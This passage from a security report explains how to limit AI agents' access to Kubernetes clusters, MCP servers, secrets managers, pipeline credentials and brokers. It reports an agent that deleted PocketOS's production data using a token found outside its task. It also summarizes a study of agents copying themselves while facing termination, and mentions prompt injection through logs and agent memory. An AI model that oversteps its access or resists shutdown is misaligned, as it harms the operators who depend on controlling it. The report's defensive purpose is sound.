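An agent without that permission can still come across passwords. ConfigMaps are meant for ordinary settings, but a developer may store a database address there that includes the password. A Deployment can contain a password as a plain environment variable. Programs may also print passwords in their logs, particularly in error messages about failed connections, which the shop's agent needs to read. Withholding log access would prevent this leak but also make the fault much harder to find. It is better to stop the program from logging passwords and to replace any that have already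 appeared there.

In case a secret leaks, the official advice is to use short-lived secrets and set up alerts for unusual behaviour, such as one user reading many Secrets at once. External secret stores can also keep secret values outside the cluster's database.

Logs can also carry prompt injections, a risk Andrew Martin of the security company Control Plane discusses in KubeFM's *Securing AI agents in Kubernetes*. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a layered design for securing such agents, reports that many now keep memories between sessions. A planted instruction that enters an agent's memory during one investigation could therefore influence the next.

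### Admission policies and dry runs

An admission policy can reject a harmful change that an agent otherwise has permission to make. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* gives the example of a policy that requires every Deployment to have at least two replicas (`object.spec.replicas >= 2`). The policy has no effect until an administrator adds a binding, a second object that sets where the policy applies and what happens when a request fails the check. Kubernetes can deny the request, return a warning or record the failure in the audit log. An agent may ignore a warning, so enforcing a firm limit requires denying the request.

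The example shows why teams have to test policies. Kubernetes treats scaling a Deployment as a separate operation from editing it, and the example policy names only Deployments, so it may not block scaling. The tutorial invites readers to try scaling to zero. A team that relies on the rule should run the same test with its agent's account and extend the policy if the request succeeds.

Existing objects are also unaffected, so a service that already runs as a single copy stays that way. Some policies apply to namespaces based on their labels, and anyone with full access to a namespace can change most of those labels, so the shop's agent shouldn't have that access.

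A dry run shows what the API server would do with a change. The server fills in default values, checks the request and applies the admission rules, then returns the resulting object without saving it, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019). Under the original design, Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the reply should match that of a real request as closely as possible. A reviewer can see changes that the agent's file doesn't show, such as a setting that an admission rule adds.

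But the controllers never act on a dry run, so it can't show whether the new version of checkout will start or log in to the database. An agent also needs the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, and nothing in the cluster makes it do the dry run first.

### What an audit log records

An audit log can show which account changed the checkout service and when. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the API server records nothing unless an administrator supplies an audit policy, which sets the level of detail for each kind of request:

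| Level | What the log would contain after an agent edits checkout |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Metadata | The account, time, action and object |
| Request | The same, plus the change that the agent sent |
| RequestResponse | The same, plus the server's reply |

At the metadata level, the shop could see that the agent edited the checkout Deployment at 2:05 p.m., but not whether it changed the version or the number of copies. Recording more detail can put passwords in the log, which the example policy in the documentation avoids by recording only metadata for Secrets. Kubernetes uses the first rule that matches a request, so a broad rule near the top can override a more detailed one below it.

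Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a team whose own agents had access to its cluster. When something went wrong, the team couldn't tell from the audit log alone who had done what, or why. It traced the problem to its audit settings.

Better audit log settings can't fully show why the agent made a request, because the API server receives the request but not the conversation that led to it. The shop would also have to keep the agent's transcripts and match them to the audit log by account and time.

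### Deployment through a reviewed repository

An agent may not need a deployment account if the cluster uses GitOps. With GitOps tools such as Argo CD and Flux, a controller inside the cluster compares what is running with files in a repository and updates the cluster to match. In *native admission policy*, younsl recommends this approach for production because it provides a history of changes and lets colleagues review them as pull requests.

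Suppose the agent finds that checkout needs more memory. Its diagnosis role lets it read the evidence but not change the Deployment, so it opens a pull request that raises the memory limit. The lead developer merges it, and the controller then makes the change with its own credential, which never has to leave the cluster. The pipeline no longer needs a cluster credential for deployments either.

This shifts much of the control over the cluster from the cluster login to the repository. Anyone who can merge into the branch the controller follows can change whatever the controller can change, even without a cluster account. If the agent can push straight to that branch, removing its deployment role does very little to limit what it can change in the cluster. Branch protection and required reviews therefore become part of the cluster's security.

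If the controller has full control of the cluster and the repository contains role definitions, a pull request could give the agent's account more permissions. The shop could limit the controller to the "shop" namespace, or keep role definitions and admission policies in a separate repository that the agent can't write to.

Review can slow the response to an outage, so teams may keep an emergency login for people who need to change the cluster directly. Those people also have to update the repository, or the controller may reverse their fix. An agent that finds the login can bypass both the repository and the review, so the login shouldn't be stored on a machine where the agent runs.

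### Read-only modes in MCP servers

MCP servers for Kubernetes have different defaults. A comparison from June 2026 by mcp.directory, a website that lists MCP servers, includes these four:

| MCP server | Can change the cluster by default? | Setting that controls changes |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's `aks-mcp` | No | `--access-level` can allow changes or administration |
| `containers/kubernetes-mcp-server` | Yes | `--read-only` prevents them |
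| `feiskyer/mcp-kubernetes-server` | Yes | `--disable-write` prevents them |
| `strowk/mcp-k8s-go` | Yes | `--readonly` prevents them |

Azure's default is safer because someone has to decide to let the agent make changes. With the other three, an agent can make any change the login allows if the developer forgets the setting. Microsoft notes that the cluster's and Azure's own access rules limit everything its server does, so write mode can't give an agent more access than the login has.

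The names of these modes can mislead. Glama's *MCP Server Kubernetes* describes another server with a "non-destructive" mode that still lets an agent create and update objects. An update can do as much damage as a deletion, for instance by setting the number of checkout pods to zero. The server hides sensitive values when an agent requests Secrets, but not when those values appear in logs.

pkg.go.dev's *mcp kubernetes* covers a separate Azure server, which offers its write and administration tools only outside read-only mode. Those tools include running commands in containers and moving all the work off a machine. Like the settings of HashiCorp's MCP server, a read-only mode doesn't limit commands that the agent runs in its own shell. The diagnosis role is a firmer limit because the API server enforces it for both routes.

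### Evidence from agents that operate clusters

There is less evidence about how agents behave in clusters than in pipelines. Researchers have examined thousands of pipeline workflows and tested attacks on GitHub itself, but figures on how often agents take harmful actions during ordinary cluster work are hard to find.

For a small test in *Can An AI Agent Debug Kubernetes?*, Billey (2026) set up a demonstration shop with 12 services on a local cluster and introduced five faults. One program had too little memory, one kept crashing, one referred to a version that didn't exist, and one had a health check that pointed to a missing page. The fifth fault scaled the shopping cart's database to zero copies, which made the whole shop return errors.

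Billey tried three open-source tools. k8sgpt runs fixed checks and can then ask a model to explain the results. With kubectl-ai, the model chooses what to inspect and continues until it can explain and fix the problem. kagent runs agents inside Kubernetes. Billey concludes that the tools diagnose well, and one repaired the cluster by itself. The trial used five staged faults in a demonstration shop with no customer data, so it can't establish how often such a repair would break something else or lose real data.

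*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) studies the narrower risk that agents will copy themselves. In one setting, the researchers tell an agent that it runs as a service on a Kubernetes cluster and must keep its queue and response times healthy. In another, the agent has to maintain a service while facing termination. Variants of the first prompt remove parts of the task, which helps separate the effect of the instructions from the agent's tendency to copy itself. Extra copies are a normal response to heavy load, so their presence alone isn't evidence of harm. The study provides little evidence about more common dangers, such as deleting the wrong database or exposing a password.

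Without better measurements, a team has to gather evidence about its own agent before letting it make changes. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* proposes four phases of trust, from "shadow mode" to autonomous operation. The shop could start by giving its agent only the diagnosis role and comparing its proposed fixes with those its developers make. It should record harmful proposals separately from unhelpful ones, since an agent that is usually right can still propose a change that deletes customers' orders.

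## Secrets managers

A secrets manager stores passwords and keys and releases each one only to callers with permission. A team can use one instead of leaving credentials in a developer's files, the repository or Terraform's state file. The manager controls whether an agent gets a credential, but usually not what the agent then does with it.

### One request from login to log

Suppose customers of the bicycle shop complain that they were charged twice, and an agent has to query the orders database to find out why. The shop keeps the database password in Vault, a secrets manager made by HashiCorp. The request has four steps:

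1. **Login.** The agent's process proves its identity. Vault often relies on another system to check the proof, such as the company's staff directory or the cluster's service accounts.
2. **Policy check.** Vault issues a token with the policies that an administrator chose for that identity. The agent sends the token with its request, and Vault checks whether the policies allow the request.
3. **Reply.** Vault returns the stored password or creates a new database login.
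4. **Logging.** Vault records the request and the reply.

HashiCorp's *Policies* explains that every secret and operation in Vault has a path, like a file in a folder, and that a token can do nothing at a path unless a policy allows it. Logging in a second time produces a new token but leaves the first one valid. An agent that logs in for every task may therefore leave several valid tokens behind, unless they expire quickly.

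A new Vault installation keeps no audit log until an administrator turns one on, according to HashiCorp's *Audit logging*. From then on, with a few exceptions, Vault rejects any request it can't log. HashiCorp recommends at least two log destinations, because if Vault has only one and it fails, Vault stops answering requests.

Vault's audit log replaces most text values with a keyed hash, which identifies a value without revealing it. If someone finds a database password in a public repository, an administrator can compute its hash and search the log for the requests that returned it. Vault doesn't hash numbers, so a secret stored as a number can appear in the log in readable form.

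AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's equivalent, follows the same steps but uses the permission system that covers the rest of AWS. By default, nobody can read a secret. AWS combines the policies on the caller's account or role with any policy on the secret itself, and an explicit "deny" in any of them overrides every "allow".

CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records every call to Secrets Manager, but its console shows only the last 90 days. AWS tells customers to set up a separate store for older records. The shop would need one to investigate a long-running leak, since half of the repositories in Apiiro's study had exposed a secret for much longer than 90 days.

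### Four kinds of permission

An agent that can see which secrets exist doesn't necessarily need to read them. Both services separate these permissions:

| Permission | In Vault | In AWS Secrets Manager | What the shop's agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List names | `list` | `ListSecrets` | Notice that a password has a new name |
| Read a value | `read` | `GetSecretValue` | Put the password into its prompt |
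| Change a value | `create` and `update` | `PutSecretValue` | Replace the password, so that the website can't log in |
| Change who has access | `create` and `update` on the paths for policies | `PutResourcePolicy` | Give itself or others more access |

The agent that investigated the shop's failed release needed only to list names, but neither service restricts listing as precisely as reading. A list in Vault can include the names of secrets whose values the caller can't read, so HashiCorp advises against putting sensitive information in names. AWS can't limit `ListSecrets` to particular secrets, so an agent looking for the checkout password would also learn that the shop has a secret called, say, "payroll-bank-login". If the shop knows the secret's name, it can instead allow `DescribeSecret` for that one secret, which returns details such as its name but not its value.

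The names of permissions and paths can mislead people who write access policies. Vault names its permissions after types of web request, so creating a new database login counts as `read`. AWS classes both `DescribeSecret` and `GetSecretValue` as "Read" actions, so a team that grants all "Read" actions also grants access to the passwords. A Vault rule for paths that begin with `secret/shop` also covers `secret/shop-payroll`.

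Coding agents rarely need permission to change policies, though a request to set up automatic password rotation can seem to require it. AWS recommends against giving end users administrator permissions for Secrets Manager, because turning on rotation requires full control of AWS's permission system. The same reasoning applies to an agent. It can write the rotation code for a pull request, and an administrator can turn rotation on.

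### After the password leaves the store

Once Vault returns the database password, the agent's process has its own copy. The agent can use it for the query about double charges, write it into a transcript or send it to another machine without involving Vault. Vault's log shows that the agent fetched the password at 2:05 p.m., but the shop needs the database's log to find out what the agent did with it.

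Revoking the agent's access to Vault blocks further requests, but a fixed password the agent already holds keeps working until someone changes it in the database.

The shop can reduce the number of copies of the password by having a separate program fetch it and run the query, so that only the results reach the model's prompt. This works only if the agent can't edit that program or read its memory or files. If both run under the same account, the agent may still be able to get the password.

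### Four ways to give an agent access

A team can give an agent a key directly, let it fetch the key from the store, have the store create a temporary credential, or keep the credential in a broker that makes requests for the agent. These arrangements differ in what happens after a leak:

| Arrangement | What a leak exposes | For how long | What the agent can still do wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key in the agent's settings | The key, even between tasks | Until someone replaces the key | Anything the key allows |
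| Fixed key fetched when needed | The key, once the agent has fetched it | Until someone replaces the key | Anything the key allows |
| Short-lived credential made for the task | The temporary credential | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Anything the credential allows during that time |
| Broker | Not the service's credential, but perhaps the agent's login to the broker | Until that login ends | Anything the broker accepts |

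When a fixed key is kept in a secrets manager, the log shows who fetched it, and the team can replace it in one place. But a copy that leaks after being fetched is as dangerous as one leaked from a settings file. Vault sometimes returns a duration with a fixed secret, but the secret keeps working after that duration ends because, according to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, the part of Vault that stores fixed secrets doesn't issue leases.

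For a short-lived credential, Vault creates a new database login with a lease that sets how long the login works. The agent can ask to renew the lease, but according to HashiCorp, renewals can't extend it past a maximum. When the lease ends, Vault revokes the login. An administrator can also revoke it early, or revoke every login from the same path at once after a suspected break-in. Revoking an agent's Vault token also revokes all the leases created with it, so the organization can clean up after a task by revoking one token.

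Both ways of fetching credentials leave the agent with a login to Vault. Someone who steals that login can request more credentials until it expires, so the login also needs a short lifetime and narrow policies.

### 90 days against 15 minutes

If the shop replaces a fixed key every 90 days, the key can be valid for

90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes.

A stolen fixed key with a 90-day lifetime can work for up to 8,640 times as long as a stolen 15-minute credential. If leaks happen at random moments in a credential's life, a thief has on average half its lifetime left, which is 45 days for the fixed key and seven and a half minutes for the temporary one.

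For many companies, 90 days is optimistic, since most of the old secrets that GitGuardian retested still worked after more than three years.

The factor of 8,640 applies only to how long a stolen copy works. If the fixed key and the temporary credential both allow the holder to delete the orders database, an agent can delete it with either. The agent that wiped PocketOS's production data took nine seconds, a hundredth of the temporary credential's 15 minutes. An agent that requests a new credential every 15 minutes uses 32 in an eight-hour day and has access throughout. A shorter credential life protects the shop from the agent's mistakes only if the agent's access ends with its task.

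A shorter token life would probably still have helped PocketOS. Dodds (2026) writes in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* that someone had created the token to manage web domains and that the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. A 15-minute token would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion even if it had not expired. The shop can combine both limits by giving its agent a login that can only read orders and expires after 15 minutes.

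### How a pipeline job gets a cloud credential

A job that fetches short-lived credentials has to log in first. If it uses a permanent password for that, the shop still has a long-lived secret in its pipeline. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, lets the job present a signed statement of its identity instead. At the bicycle shop, a deployment works like this:

1. The job asks GitHub for the statement, which names the repository, branch, workflow and triggering event, the environment if the job uses one, and the account that started the run.
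2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient. It then compares the statement with conditions that the shop has set.
4. If everything matches, the provider issues a temporary credential with the permissions that the shop has chosen for this kind of job.

GitHub says the resulting credential is valid only for a single job. Vault accepts the same statements, so a job can also use one to fetch secrets unrelated to the cloud provider.

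GitHub's signature proves that the statement is genuine, but anyone with a GitHub repository can get a genuine statement about their own jobs. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* therefore requires at least one condition that keeps out untrusted repositories. One condition can still be too loose:

| What the shop's cloud account checks | Which jobs can get the production credential |
|---|---|
| The owner | Jobs in any of the shop's repositories |
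| The repository | Jobs on any branch, including one where an agent has edited the workflow |
| The repository and the main branch | Jobs on main that don't use an environment |
| The repository and the production environment | Jobs that GitHub admits to that environment |

If the cloud provider checked only the repository, it would accept a statement from an unreviewed branch, which would undo much of the benefit of code review.

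The branch and environment conditions are easy to confuse because of how GitHub fills in the statement's main field, the subject. For an ordinary job on main, the subject contains the repository and the branch. If the job uses an environment, the subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch, so a condition that checks only for "production" doesn't restrict the branch. To restrict it, the shop also has to limit the production environment to the main branch in GitHub's settings, or have the cloud provider check the statement's separate branch field if it supports that.

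A team can narrow the conditions further by requiring a particular shared workflow. The shop could keep its deployment workflow in a repository that agents can't change, and the cloud provider would then refuse jobs that use any other workflow.

The subject used to identify a repository only by its name and its owner's name. If the shop gave up its GitHub name, a stranger could register it, create a repository with the old name and perhaps inherit the shop's cloud access. GitHub (2026) now adds permanent ID numbers to the subject for repositories created after 15 July 2026. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in or later rename or transfer them. When the format changes, the shop's deployments will probably fail unless it updates its cloud conditions to match.

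An agent that runs in the deployment job may be able to request the statement or use the credential that another step obtained. A job can request statements only if the workflow grants it permission, so the shop can run the agent in a separate job without that permission.

### Brokers that keep the credential

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the proxy that adds the model provider's key is one kind of broker. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another, in which the agent holds only a handle, a reference that is useless outside the broker. The agent sends the handle with its request, and the broker either makes the request with the real credential or returns a temporary token, which does give the agent a credential, but only for that one request.

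*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which the broker checks the agent's permission and carries out only the operation that permission allows. For the shop, such a broker might let the agent only look up an order by its number. The agent couldn't delete orders through the broker, even if the broker's own database login allowed deletion.

Many brokers check less than that. Dodds promotes Kody, a broker that shows agents placeholders and fills in the real keys only for internet addresses that the user has approved. Dodds says the keys never reach the model or the logs, but this is the vendor's own claim. Checking addresses wouldn't necessarily have saved PocketOS's data. If the user had approved the hosting company's address so that the agent could manage domains, the agent could also have sent that address a request to delete a storage volume.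 Dodds acknowledges that the token's excessive permissions were a separate problem.

The most detailed test results for a broker also come from a vendor. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compared a broker of about 160 lines, which they wrote for their company, VotalAI, with a system in which agents share one powerful token. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model. In the broker system, each agent gets a token that works only for its task and only with its own identity, and every tool call goes through the broker.

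| Test | Shared token | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four types of attack, such as reusing a stolen token | All succeeded | Blocked all |
| Actions open to a compromised helper agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
| Forged tokens accepted, out of 200,000 | – | 0 |
| Direct attacks on the broker's design, out of 11 | – | Resisted all |

The helper-agent figure comes from 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in an artificial environment. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so the checks themselves add almost no delay.

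The results show that the code enforces the limits it receives, but not that a team can write suitable limits for real coding tasks. The average of 1.5 actions reflects the size of the tasks in the scenarios, and in a real company one of those actions could be deleting a database. In a further test, the broker accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi report this as a known assumption of the design. They haven't released the broker, and they didn't test VotalAI's commercial product in these experiments.

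A broker also concentrates risk because it holds credentials for many services. The shop would have to protect it at least as well as Vault and run it on a machine or in a container that the agent can't control.

### Giving agents their own identities

Most current proposals would replace agents' use of a developer's login with delegation, in which a credential names both the person and the agent acting for them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, argues that delegation creates a clear record from the first step, whereas when an agent impersonates its user, other services cannot tell the two apart.

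*AI Identity* explains how the exchange works. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which issues a new token with the two identities in separate fields. If the agent passes work to another agent, the next token cannot have more permissions than the one before it. At the shop, a developer who can read and change orders could let an agent only read them. That agent could then let a helper read one day's orders, but could not let it change any.

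A token that names both the developer and the agent doesn't prove that the developer wanted a particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares several types of credential and concludes that none is sufficient alone. A login statement identifies the user, and a workload identity identifies the running program. A proof of possession shows that the sender holds a secret key tied to the token, which makes a stolen token harder to use. An agent could pass all three checks and still delete the wrong orders, so the token must also state which actions the task allows.

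Dantuluri and Sundi reach a similar conclusion from their own reading of nine standards and related techniques. None covers all eight of their requirements, which include narrowing permissions at each step, short lifetimes and checks outside the model. They also found that three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no built-in limits of this kind. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules do better because they tie each token to one server, but they don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another.

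Standards bodies are mostly trying to combine existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply established login and workload-identity standards to agents without a new protocol. Its authors work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies that sell cloud, AI or security services. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the text as the basis for its own draft. The text is a proposal for best practices and isn't yet a standard.

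The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It asked for comments in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has published a summary of them, but the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.

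Other bodies and companies have proposed similar measures:

- Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow permissions.
- Project Navi, in a response to NIST, proposes separate containers for a coding agent, a broker and a runner with greater permissions, along with temporary grants that a person approves.
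- DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026), in *NIST and AI agents*, describe an identity system that their company, the password-manager maker 1Password, is still developing.

Independent tests of these proposals are hard to find. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, places only two papers in its category for identity and delegated credentials. One adds credentials for agents to existing login standards, and the other uses cryptography to tie a tool's permissions to the context that issued them. The makers of 1Password, Kody and VotalAI's products have a commercial interest in this approach, and the VotalAI test used an artificial environment.

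Several of the underlying parts are already widely used, however. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its staff, notes that organisations can already issue tokens that are short-lived, narrow and valid only for one service. It recommends giving agents their own identities and warns against relying heavily on approval prompts. The bicycle shop could follow most of this advice with Vault as it is, by giving the agent its own Vault identity, a policy that covers one read-only database role, and a token that the shop revokes when the task ends.
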